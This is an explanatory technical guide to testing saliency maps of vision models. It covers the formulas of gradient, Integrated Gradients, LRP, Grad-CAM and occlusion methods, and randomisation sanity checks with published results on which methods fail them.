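# How to test the saliency maps of vision models and track their quality

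## What a saliency map claims and how the claim can be tested

A saliency map is an array the size of an image that scores each pixel or region by its importance to one output of a vision model. The model is usually a classifier, a neural network that gives an image a score for each class on a list. People view the map as a heatmap laid over the image, with warm colours where the scores are high. The procedure that computes the map from a model, an image and a class is called an explanation method. Engineers use saliency maps to look for faults in what a network has learned, and doctors may see one offered beside a diagnosis as a reason to believe it. Both uses depend on the map being right about the model, but a map can look right even when it is wrong.

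A heatmap's appearance does not show how faithful it is to the network. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) presents heatmaps for a classifier of hand signs from two explanation methods, Grad-CAM and its variant Grad-CAM++. The Grad-CAM++ heatmaps closely follow the fingers, while the Grad-CAM heatmaps spread over the whole hand and somewhat beyond it. Since signs differ in the position of the fingers, most viewers would trust the tighter maps. But when the network was given only the region highlighted by Grad-CAM++, its confidence fell by 97.40% on average. The paper concludes that the sharper maps are less faithful, because the network also uses the rest of the hand. A tighter region leaves less of the photograph, however, so its size alone could explain part of the fall. A second test used random deletion as a control. Over 200 test images,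 deleting pixels in the order of their Grad-CAM scores lowered the class probability about 2.6 times as fast as deleting pixels at random.

A heatmap also hides what went into it. Written out in full, a saliency map is the value of a function,

$$M = E(f, x, c; s),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the image, $c$ the target class (the output whose score the map should explain) and $s$ the settings. The settings include the network layer, the baseline image that stands for "no evidence", the number of random samples, the random seed and the normalisation. A method with all its settings fixed is an explanation pipeline. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics of these methods, argue that no method is free of assumptions and that a heatmap has meaning only relative to the choices behind it. Even the simplest method leaves room for choice.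 A colour image has three gradient values per pixel, and as Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, a textbook from the University of Tübingen, describe, the original gradient maps kept the largest of the three, whereas a later paper added them up and clipped the result at the 99th percentile.

### How the main methods compute a map

In what follows, $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$ and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$.

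The gradient method takes the derivative of the score with respect to each pixel,

$$M_i = \left|\frac{\partial f_c(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

Mucsányi and colleagues illustrate the derivative with invented numbers. If one colour value of one pixel rises from 232 to 233 and the cat score drops from 96.5% to 96.4%, the derivative is approximately −0.1 percentage points per unit. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the derivative for every pixel at once. The resulting maps tend to be noisy, and SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps over noisy copies of the image. Gradient times input multiplies each signed derivative by the pixel value, $M_i = x_i \, \partial f_c(x)/\partial x_i$.

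Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline image $x'$, often a black one, and moves in a straight line towards the real image, averaging the gradient on the way:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_c(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

Programs approximate the integral with a sum over about 20 to 300 steps. The scores of all pixels add up to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, a property called completeness. Because the factor in front of the integral is zero wherever the image matches the baseline, a black baseline gives every black pixel a score of exactly zero. The body of a black camera then adds nothing to the map for "camera", however the network uses it.

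Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Many networks use ReLU units, which let positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. In an ordinary backward pass, the gradient flows through such a unit only if the unit's input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also requires the gradient to be positive. Mucsányi and colleagues see no justification for this rule and compare the method's maps to the output of an edge detector.

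Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) dispenses with derivatives and passes a quantity called relevance from the output back to the pixels. The output starts with relevance $f_c(x)$. Each unit $j$ then divides its relevance $R_j$ among the units $i$ that feed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}} R_j, \qquad z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij},$$

where $x_i$ is here the activation of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to $j$. If two units contributed 3 and 1 to a unit that holds relevance 2, they receive 1.5 and 0.5 (invented numbers). The total stays the same from layer to layer. Implementations usually add a small constant to the denominator, which can otherwise come close to zero, and they often apply different rules at different depths. "LRP" without its rules is therefore an incomplete description of a pipeline.

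Grad-CAM works on the feature maps of a late layer, small grids $A^k$ that record where in the image the network found its $k$-th learned feature. It averages the gradient of the class score over each grid to obtain a weight, adds up the weighted grids and discards negative values:

$$M = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big), \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}},$$

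with $Z$ the number of cells in the grid. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image. On the hand-sign network the grid had 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, so no Grad-CAM map from that layer could resolve the border of a single finger. The smooth blobs in a Grad-CAM heatmap come from the enlargement.

Occlusion needs no access to the inside of the model. It covers a patch $p$ with a reference value, runs the model again and records the drop,

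$$M_p = f_c(x) - f_c(x \text{ without } p),$$

then moves the patch along. RISE replaces the single patch with thousands of random masks $m_n$, each of which hides some of the image and leaves the rest visible. It scores a pixel by how high the class score tends to be when that pixel is visible:

$$M = \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[m]}\sum_{n=1}^{N} f_c(x \odot m_n)\, m_n.$$

Here $\odot$ multiplies image and mask pixel by pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[m]$ is the average mask value. Both methods are slow, and their results depend on what fills the hidden area.

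Attention rollout applies to vision transformers, networks that cut the image into patches and let every patch draw information from the others through tables of attention weights. Let $A_L$ be the attention table of layer $L$, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads, and $I$ the identity matrix, which stands for the information that bypasses the layer. Rollout multiplies the layers together,

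$$R_L = \tfrac{1}{2}(A_L + I)\,R_{L-1}, \qquad R_0 = I,$$

and reads the map from the row of the class token, an extra element from which the network makes its prediction. No class score occurs in the formula, so the map is the same for "dog" as for "cat". It also needs a class token. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, a benchmark of 13 methods on eight backbones (network architectures that extract image features), could compute rollout only for the plain vision transformer.

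### Slope, share and removal

Two simple functions, both used by Sarpong and Commey, are enough to show that these procedures measure different things. The function $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply from zero and is almost flat by $x = 1$, like a network's score once there is ample evidence for a class. The function $x_1 x_2$ is nonzero only when both inputs are, much as a class might require both a wheel and a frame. The slope and removal entries in the product column follow from simple arithmetic.

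| Question | $1 - e^{-5x}$ at $x = 1$, baseline 0 | $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), baseline (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Local slope (gradient) | 0.034 | 1 and 1 |
| Share of the output (Integrated Gradients) | 0.993 | ½ and ½ |
| Effect of removal (occlusion) | 0.993 | 1 and 1 |

The methods give different answers on these functions, and none of the answers is an error. On the levelled-off function, the gradient makes the only input look irrelevant although it accounts for the whole output. On the product, removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the removal effects add up to 2, while Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each input. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), Integrated Gradients returns 0 and 1 for the same model and input, because only the second input now differs from the baseline.

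LRP, like Integrated Gradients, apportions the output, and RISE belongs with occlusion. Grad-CAM multiplies gradients by activations at one inner layer, and its scores do not add up to the output pixel by pixel. Rollout describes how information is routed through the network, which answers none of the three questions. These differences matter when choosing a test. A gradient map may be correct about infinitesimal changes and still do badly on a test that deletes whole regions, because that test measures the effect of removal, as occlusion does. Users mostly care about that effect too. Mucsányi and colleagues doubt that anyone needs to know why a network made its prediction for this image rather than for one infinitesimally different.

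### Why a convincing map is no evidence

Researchers can seldom test a saliency map by comparing it with the true one. Mucsányi and colleagues explain that people cannot write down the true explanation of a network's output because they do not know which cues the network used, and if they did, they would not need an explanation method. The exceptions are images constructed so that the decisive evidence is in a known place.

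A viewer can judge only whether a map makes sense given the image and the label, and this judgment uses no information about the model. Suppose a map for "husky" highlights the snow. The method may have failed, or the network may really recognise huskies by snow and the map has exposed the fault. Mucsányi and colleagues point out that a viewer cannot tell a bad map from a bad model just by looking. A map that highlights the dog can also mislead, since it may be wrong about a network that relies on snow. They use the term "confirmation bias" for approving a map because it matches what a person would have looked at. Scoring maps against boxes drawn around the object has the same weakness, because the boxes also come from the image and the label.

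Research on explanation distinguishes plausibility, which is how well an explanation satisfies a person, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it describes the model's own process. Jacovi and Goldberg formalised this distinction in 2020, and *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) restates it.

Early papers on saliency maps judged them by plausibility. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) found that none of the papers that introduced gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad had evaluated its method quantitatively. The SmoothGrad paper gave the lack of ground truth as its reason for judging by eye. Practice has since changed, at least in part. The hand-sign paper and *AgroVisNet* (2026), which introduces a leaf-disease classifier, both report numbers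 against a random control. *AgroVisNet* also warns that a plausible-looking map is not itself evidence of faithfulness.

### The form of a testable claim

The AgroVisNet results also show why a test needs an agreed criterion as well as a measurement. AgroVisNet deleted pixels from the highest score downwards and computed the area under the curve of the class probability, where a smaller area means a faster fall and a better map. The two explanation methods tested scored 0.356 and 0.340, while random deletion scored 0.225, better than either. The paper attributes this to leaves that fill most of the frame, with evidence spread all over them, and gives more weight to two other measures on which the maps beat the control. That may well be the right reading, but the maps would have failed if deletion had been the agreed criterion. Readers can't tell whether a map passed unless they know which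 measure was meant to decide the result and what score was required.

A claim about saliency maps becomes testable once it specifies a fixed explanation pipeline, a property, a way to measure it, and a threshold set before anyone sees the results.

Nishankar and colleagues give a good example of a fixed pipeline. They resized every image to 224 × 224 pixels, explained the model's predicted class, and set the random seed to 0. They chose the Grad-CAM layer by a stated rule for each architecture, without searching for the layer that gave the best results, and converted each map to absolute values scaled between 0 and 1. Another laboratory could recompute the same maps from that description and the named software. If someone changes the layer after a poor result, the new maps belong to a different pipeline and need their own test.

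The claim that a saliency map is faithful must be precise enough to be proved false. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, requires a faithful explanation to identify all image regions that substantially influence the output and no others. This definition still needs a numerical threshold for "substantially". *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concerns text, but its definition also applies to images. It defines faithfulness relative to a model, a family of interventions and a tolerance, and requires the scores to predict the observed effect of each intervention to within that tolerance. It also requires the model to have been trained on such altered inputs. Most image classifiers were not trained on photographs with a grey square in them, so many common tests on images do not meet this condition.

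*AnswerMap* (2026) describes the procedure concisely. It explains a system that answers questions about images, using a map that is meant to mark the region on which an answer depended. The map passes as faithful if removing that region makes a correct answer wrong, but removing a random region of the same size does not. The random region matters as much as the marked one, because removing any large enough part of an image may change the answer.

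Thresholds need controls as well. One common measure of localisation, the pointing game, counts how often the highest-scored pixel of a map falls inside a box around the object. Nishankar and colleagues found that a randomly placed point would score 0.61 on their images, since the boxes are large and mostly central. Gradient maps for one transformer, Swin-B, scored 0.62, which would look like moderate success without the control but is barely better than chance. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) built controls into its pass rule for heatmaps of chest X-rays. A heatmap counts as faithful only if it overlaps the marked finding more than it overlaps shifted, distant and resized boxes, and if covering the high-scored patches changes the model's output. Every vision-language model in that audit failed at least one part of the test, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed every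 part, so the rule can at least distinguish between some models.

The numbers in this example of a complete claim are invented. A given network's Grad-CAM maps for the predicted class, computed from the last convolutional layer, are faithful in this sense: on 500 held-out images that the network classifies correctly, blurring the highest-scoring 10% of pixels changes the prediction at least 30 percentage points more often than blurring a random region of equal area. This claim is about the pipeline over a set of images, so it doesn't guarantee that any single map is faithful.

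Testers mainly examine five properties. Dependence on the model means the map changes when the network's learned weights change. Dependence on the image means the map would differ for another image. Stability means the map stays nearly the same under changes that should not matter, such as faint noise or a new random seed. Faithfulness means the scores match the effect of image regions on the model's output. Localisation means high scores fall inside a marked region. It is informative about the map only where there is independent reason to think the model uses that region.

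### Measuring how alike two maps are

Tests of dependence and of stability both compare one map with another, so they need a similarity measure. Three are in common use.

Spearman rank correlation ignores the scores themselves and compares their order. Each map's $n$ pixels receive ranks from highest to lowest, and if $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pixel $i$, then, in the absence of ties,

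$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}.$$

The rank correlation between two maps is 1 if they order the pixels identically, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other's order. It depends on whether the pipeline keeps the signs of the scores, because a strongly negative pixel ranks last in a signed map but near the top after the pipeline takes absolute values.

The structural similarity index (SSIM) comes from research on image quality and compares local patterns. For two small windows $a$ and $b$ at the same position in the two maps, with means $\mu$, variances $\sigma^2$ and covariance $\sigma_{ab}$,

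$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + C_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + C_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + C_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + C_2)},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The final figure is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1. SSIM depends on how the pipeline scales the maps. In a window where both maps are zero, only the constants remain and the result is 1, so two maps with large empty areas can score high while they disagree about the object.

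Top-pixel overlap looks only at the pixels that a viewer would notice. It takes the $k$ highest-scored pixels of each map and divides the number they have in common by $k$. Here are two invented maps of nine pixels:

```
Map A             Map B
0.9  0.7  0.1     0.8  0.3  0.1
0.6  0.3  0.2     0.7  0.6  0.2
0.0  0.4  0.5     0.0  0.4  0.5
```

With $k = 3$, the top pixels of map A are the upper left, upper centre and middle left. Those of map B are the upper left, middle left and centre. The maps share two of the three, so the overlap is 0.67. Some papers divide instead by the number of distinct pixels across both sets, which is four here, and would report 0.50. The Spearman correlation is higher than both, at 0.78, because six of the nine pixels keep their rank and five of those six are outside the top three in both maps. This effect can be much stronger on a real image, where the background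 may take up most of the area. Two unrelated maps of nine pixels would share a third of their top three on average, so a tester should compare the 0.67 with 0.33, not with zero.

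## Checking that the map depends on the weights, the labels and the image

A tester can change the model, the image or the target class, keep the other two fixed, and compute the saliency map again. If the map stays the same, it carries no information about what changed. For example, if a map for "husky" looks the same after the tester replaces all the network's learned weights with random numbers, it cannot show how the network recognises huskies.

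*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) turned this idea into two checks, one on the network's weights and one on its training labels. Both are modelled on statistical randomisation tests, which compare a real experiment with a scrambled copy. Other researchers have made the same comparison with a scrambled image or a different target class.

### How to run the checks

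The weight randomisation test compares the maps of a trained network with those of the same network after random values replace its learned weights. The cascading version works from the output layer down:

1. Choose a set of images, fix the explanation pipeline and compute a map for each image from the trained network. Record the target class of each map and keep it for the rest of the test. A pipeline that always explains the predicted class would otherwise switch classes as the network breaks down, and two ingredients would change at once.
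2. Replace the weights of the output layer with random values from the kind of distribution that initialises a network before training. Include the biases and the batch-normalisation variables, which rescale the signals between layers.
3. Compute the maps again and measure how similar each one is to the original. Use rank correlation both with and without the signs of the scores, since the two can disagree.
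4. Randomise the next layer down, leave the layers above it random, and repeat step 3. Continue until no learned weights remain.
5. Plot the similarity against the number of randomised layers, next to the similarity of two unrelated maps.

The other version randomises one layer at a time. The tester reloads all the trained weights before each step, so any change in the map comes from a single layer.

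The label randomisation test needs a second network:

1. Shuffle the labels of the training images, so that each image keeps its pixels but receives some other image's label.
2. Train a fresh network of the same architecture on the shuffled data until its training accuracy exceeds 95%. Its accuracy on new images should be no better than guessing.
3. Compute maps for the same test images and classes from this network and from one trained on the true labels.
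4. Measure the similarity of each pair.

A network can fit shuffled labels only by memorising them, because nothing in the images predicts them. The accuracy threshold ensures that the network has done so. Without it, the maps might differ merely because one network had barely trained. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of random diagnoses assigned to CT scans. If a network trained on these produces the same maps as one trained on the real diagnoses, the maps do not explain how the scans relate to the diagnoses. The test requires a full training run, so it takes more compute than the other checks.

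Pixel shuffling changes the image:

1. Compute the map for an image.
2. Rearrange the pixels at random, which keeps every colour value but destroys all shapes.
3. Compute the map for the shuffled image and the same class.
4. Measure the distance between the two maps, and compare it with the distance between the maps of two unrelated images.

This check is easy to pass. Any procedure that copies the outlines in a photograph will produce a different map when the outlines are gone, even if it doesn't use a network. The check also applies only to drastic changes to the image, since faint noise should barely change a good map.

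A change of target class is the cheapest check, because the network and the image stay as they are:

1. Compute the map for the class with the highest score.
2. Compute it again for another class, chosen at random or because a second object in the image belongs to it.
3. Measure the similarity, and average over many images.

Attention rollout fails by construction, since no class score enters its formula.

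### What the first tests found

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight test on Inception v3, a large convolutional network trained on ImageNet photographs, and on small networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion MNIST (items of clothing). Some of the small networks were convolutional and others had only fully connected layers. The cascade went through Inception v3 in 17 steps, one block of layers per step. The label test, which requires extra training, used only the small networks.

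They measured similarity by Spearman correlation with and without signs, by SSIM, and by the correlation between histograms of edge directions in each part of a map. To calibrate the measures, they compared the gradient maps of 50 ImageNet images with random noise, and all four measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. Noise is a lenient reference because the maps of two different photographs may already resemble each other a little, for instance when both objects are in the middle.

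Gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation maps showed no change at any step of the cascade in any network, and neither did the maps of Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map. In one example, a network estimated a child's age from an X-ray of the bones. The Guided Backpropagation map from the trained network was virtually indistinguishable from the map from a network with random weights. After training on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation maps looked somewhat different, but they still gave positive scores to most of the digit, and a viewer could easily have accepted them.

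On Inception v3, the SSIM values of Grad-CAM stayed as high as those of the two methods that failed, possibly because large areas were empty in both maps being compared. A tester who relied on SSIM alone might have failed Grad-CAM.

The other detail is a bug in the original code that kept the maps of Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM identical when the test reached the early layers. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) confirmed the bug in *When Explanations Lie*, but they still got identical Guided Backpropagation maps after randomising the last layer of VGG-16, another ImageNet network. Guided Backpropagation therefore does fail the test for the upper layers, where the network forms its decision, but the claim of "no change at any step" was too strong.

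Integrated Gradients and gradient times input received a mixed verdict. The outline of a bird remained visible in their maps after several blocks of Inception v3 had become random, and the rank correlation without signs stayed high. With signs, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. The cause is the pixel value that both methods multiply into the score. Suppose four pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 5, and two random networks give them these gradients (all numbers are invented):

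| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, network A | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| Gradient, network B | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gradient times input, A | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |
| Gradient times input, B | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | 2.0 |

The two maps have opposite signs, but a heatmap of absolute values would highlight pixels 3 and 4 in both. Adebayo and colleagues saw the same effect when they multiplied real images by random vectors. The image dominated the result, especially for digits on a black background. A pipeline that discards signs can therefore fail this test even when the signed version of the same method passes.

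Adebayo and colleagues also compared the maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp transitions in brightness without using a network. The two looked strikingly similar, and the maps from Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the closest match. Part of the resemblance comes from convolution itself. In a network with a single 3 × 3 filter, the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine ReLU units around it are active. The same units are active everywhere on a uniform surface, so the gradient is constant there, but it changes at an edge because the pattern of active units changes. Both random and trained filters produce this effect. An edge detector would pass the pixel-shuffling check and fail the other three.

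### Why Guided Backpropagation reproduces the image

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, proved that in a simple network with random weights, Guided Backpropagation approximately returns the input image. Their network has one convolutional layer with filters $w_i$, which slide over small patches $y_j$ of the image, followed by a layer of weights $V$ that leads to the class scores:

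$$f_k(x) = \sum_i \sum_j V_{ijk}\,\max(0,\; w_i \cdot y_j).$$

At patch $j$, Guided Backpropagation keeps only active units and positive signals, so it adds up

$$\sum_{i\,:\;w_i \cdot y_j > 0} \max(0, V_{ijk})\; w_i.$$

Every filter in this sum responded positively to the patch, so it points at least roughly in the patch's direction. The filters' components perpendicular to $y_j$ vary at random and cancel when there are many filters, while their components along $y_j$ add up, so the result looks like the patch. The class $k$ affects the sum only through positive weights that are unrelated to the filters' directions.

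A small invented example shows the cancellation. The patch has two pixels, (1, 0). The filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), and the network contains two copies of each, one with output weight +1 and one with −1. Only the first two filters respond to the patch. The ordinary gradient adds each of these filters once and subtracts it once, which gives (0, 0). Guided Backpropagation drops the subtracted terms and returns (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), which is the patch at twice the brightness. For another class with the signs of all output weights reversed, it returns (2, 0) again. In a real random network the gradient does not cancel exactly, and Nie and colleagues show that noise remains.

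Small filters help make the picture clear, because copying a larger patch accurately requires more random filters. For patches of 3 × 3 colour pixels, Nie and colleagues estimate that this takes up to the order of a thousand filters. In their experiments, a convolutional network with only 64 filters gave a better picture of the input than a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

Training only partly changes the outcome. Trained filters in the first layer respond mainly to edges, so patches without edges disappear from the map, leaving a cleaned-up image. Nie and colleagues argue that the choice of class still makes no difference, because all units in the first dense layer send back nearly the same picture. Their evidence is that two units in VGG-16 have similar weight histograms. This argument is less rigorous than the theorem, since two units can have the same histogram but different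 individual weights.

Their measurements do agree with the conclusion. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues computed maps for two randomly chosen classes and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for Guided Backpropagation, in both a trained VGG-16 and one with random weights. They also altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the Guided Backpropagation map hardly changed.

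Nie and colleagues then loaded trained weights into only part of VGG-16. When all the convolutional layers were trained, the map looked almost the same whether the dense layers were trained or random. Randomising only the first convolutional layer blurred the map, and randomising a middle one left more of the background in it. Early layers do affect Guided Backpropagation, as expected from the corrected version of the weight test. They act as an image filter, and the layers that distinguish classes contribute almost nothing.

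### Backward rules that converge to one direction

Layer-wise relevance propagation can fail for a different reason. One popular rule, the $z^+$ rule, passes on only positive contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(0, z_{ij})}{\sum_{i'} \max(0, z_{i'j})}\, R_j.$$

Deep Taylor Decomposition and Excitation Backpropagation, two related methods, use the same rule, in which each layer multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, which sends every vector to a multiple of the same vector. The relevance assigned at the top layer therefore changes only the overall strength of the map, and normalisation removes that difference.

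The convergence can be very fast. Suppose that every layer has two units (the numbers are invented). The first unit sends 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second unit sends 40% and 60%. Two opposite starting points, which might stand for two classes, become almost identical within a few layers:

| Layers passed | Start at (1, 0) | Start at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
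| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |
| 5 | (0.57, 0.43) | (0.57, 0.43) |

Sixt and colleagues tested a wide range of methods on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with 200 ImageNet images. When they explained a random class instead of the correct one, the converging methods gave nearly identical maps, with SSIM very close to 1. The other methods scored between 0.4 and 0.8. In one photograph, the $z^+$ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were indistinguishable by eye. The methods split into the same two groups in the weight test. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared each new map with the negative of the original and kept the higher similarity. Without this step, a tester may mistake a sign reversal for a real change.

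They also devised a more direct test that leaves the weights unchanged. It propagates two random relevance vectors from an upper layer to the image and measures the cosine of the angle between the results. A value of 1 means that the results point the same way, so the starting vector had no influence on the pattern. Nearly every method with a modified backward pass reached at least 0.99. Guided Backpropagation is in this group, but only the measurement supports including it. The theorem doesn't cover it, because its test for positive signals breaks the matrix argument in the proof.

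DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference image, was the exception. Its rules let positive and negative relevance influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged too, which is good evidence that the loss of negative values causes the problem. The plain LRP rule keeps both signs and, like the original DeepLIFT, does not converge. In a common type of ReLU network, it is equivalent to gradient times input.

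Many users of LRP apply the plain rule in the dense layers and a mostly positive rule in the convolutional layers. With this combination, randomizing the weights of VGG-16 made whole areas of the maps stronger or weaker but left the fine detail the same. On ResNet-50, the convergence remained. A result for "LRP" therefore applies only to the rules and architecture tested.

Sixt and colleagues suggest that the fault went unnoticed because most benchmark photographs contain one labelled object. On these photographs, a map that marks the same object for every target class still looks correct. Images with two objects of different classes are therefore better for the change-of-class check.

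### Object detectors

An object detector outputs a class and four box coordinates for each object, and each of these five outputs can have its own saliency map. The map for the left edge of the box may depend on the network differently from the map for "person", so the checks have to cover both. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues, 2023) tested both kinds of map on three detectors, Faster R-CNN, SSD and EfficientDet-D0. The maps came from Guided Backpropagation and Integrated Gradients, each with and without SmoothGrad. The weight test randomised a growing share of the weights, starting from the last layers, and was limited to 15 images by computing time.

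Guided Backpropagation behaved differently across detectors. On EfficientDet-D0, its maps turned into noise as the weights became random. EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLU units, so the method's special backward rule never applies and it reduces to the ordinary gradient. On Faster R-CNN, random weights produced a checkerboard pattern. SSIM between the maps of the trained and random networks stayed comparatively high because both contained this pattern, although it had shifted across the image.

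For the label test, Padmanabhan and colleagues trained a version of SSD to find marine debris. They gave one copy random class labels and added random noise to the box coordinates, then trained it until it reached a mean average precision of 80% on its own training data. The maps of the two copies differed for every method. The maps for a chain changed substantially, while those for other objects changed mainly in texture and strength, so Padmanabhan and colleagues recommend running the checks separately for each class.

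Padmanabhan and colleagues report that all methods pass the weight test, but they conclude that SSD's maps are insensitive to random weights and that only EfficientDet-D0 passes both tests. These findings do not fit together well, partly because of the scoring. The researchers rated the maps by eye on six criteria, such as a change of texture, and counted a single favourable mark as a pass. This threshold was so low that even Guided Backpropagation on Faster R-CNN passed.

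### Larger networks and vision transformers

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) applied a weight test and pixel shuffling to ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers that tell cats from dogs or perform similar two-class tasks. The checks used photographs of pets. For the weight test, they reinitialised ten randomly selected layers instead of using a cascade. They reported degradation, which is one minus the absolute correlation between the old and new maps, so 0 means no change and 1 means no correlation. For pixel shuffling, they reported the Euclidean distance between the two maps.

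| Network | Weights: gradient | Weights: Integrated Gradients | Weights: Grad-CAM | Pixels: gradient | Pixels: Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.788 | 0.688 | 0.619 | 0.007 | 0.082 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.890 | 0.803 | 0.575 | 0.010 | 0.101 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.740 | 0.722 | 0.570 | 0.015 | 0.069 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained | 0.832 | 0.800 | 0.693 | 0.030 | 0.000 |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 0.848 | 0.713 | 0.593 | 0.003 | 0.026 |
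| ResNet-50, pretrained | 0.998 | 0.994 | 0.904 | 0.082 | 0.030 |

All the maps depended considerably on the weights. Grad-CAM's maps degraded the least of the five methods in every network that Cedro and Chlebus checked. This may be because its maps are coarse rather than because they depend less on the weights. They come from a small grid, 7 × 7 cells in a ResNet, and two maps with so few independent values correlate more by chance.

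The pixel results are harder to interpret because they are distances, which, unlike correlations, grow with the scale of the maps. The distance of 0.000 for Grad-CAM on the transformer could mean that the map ignores the arrangement of the pixels, or only that its values are tiny. Measuring the distance between the maps of two unrelated photographs would show which.

The checks were also small, using 32 test images per seed, all from the dataset on which the maps had matched the marked regions best. Ten layers make up more than half of ResNet-18 but only a tenth of ResNet-101, so the networks were not damaged equally. The five methods included none that earlier work had found to fail, such as Guided Backpropagation, so the results do not show whether this version of the test would catch a bad method.

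The clearest difference is between the two ResNet-50 networks. The one pretrained on ImageNet had higher degradation for all five methods, which suggests that its maps depend more closely on what it has learned. However, the maps of pretrained networks were not better at localisation overall. Cedro and Chlebus compared pretrained networks with networks trained from scratch in 60 tests of how well the maps matched regions marked by people. Half of the tests found a significant difference, with the pretrained network ahead in 15 and the other level or ahead in 15. A third of the 60 tests involved a pretrained DenseNet whose training had not converged, so the even split is weak evidence about pretraining in general, but it is still a reason to report dependence on the weights and localisation separately.

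## Interpreting a pass or a fail in a randomisation test

The similarity measured in a weight randomisation test depends not only on the explanation method but also on whether the tester keeps the signs of the scores, which images they use and which layers they randomise first. A noisy method can also get a low similarity whatever its merits. Since 2018, researchers have raised objections on all four points. Some are reasons to doubt a fail, and others are reasons to doubt a pass.

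### Signs and shared zeros

The dispute began with a workshop paper that preceded *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that networks with random weights produce maps similar to those of trained networks, both visually and by rank correlation. In reply, *A Note about* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018) defended Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and Taly had introduced with a colleague the year before. It examined only that method, using only MNIST digits, and attributed the high correlation to two choices in the analysis.

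One choice was to take absolute values before comparing the maps. Suppose that a trained network and a random one give four pixels these scores (all numbers are invented):

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 4 | −3 | 2 | −1 |
| Random network | −4 | 3 | 2 | −1 |

The absolute values are 4, 3, 2 and 1 in both rows, so their rank correlation is 1.0. With the signs kept, the ranks are 1, 4, 2, 3 in the first row and 4, 1, 2, 3 in the second. The squared differences add up to 18, and the correlation is $1 - 6 \cdot 18/(4 \cdot 15) = -0.8$. The two pixels with the largest absolute scores have switched between evidence for the class and evidence against it, and this switch is lost when the signs are dropped.

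The other choice was to include the black pixels, which always score zero against a black baseline and make up nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image. Once the signs are gone, these pixels tie for last place in both maps, which counts as agreement. If a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and unrelated, the expected rank correlation in a large image is about

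$$\frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}.$$

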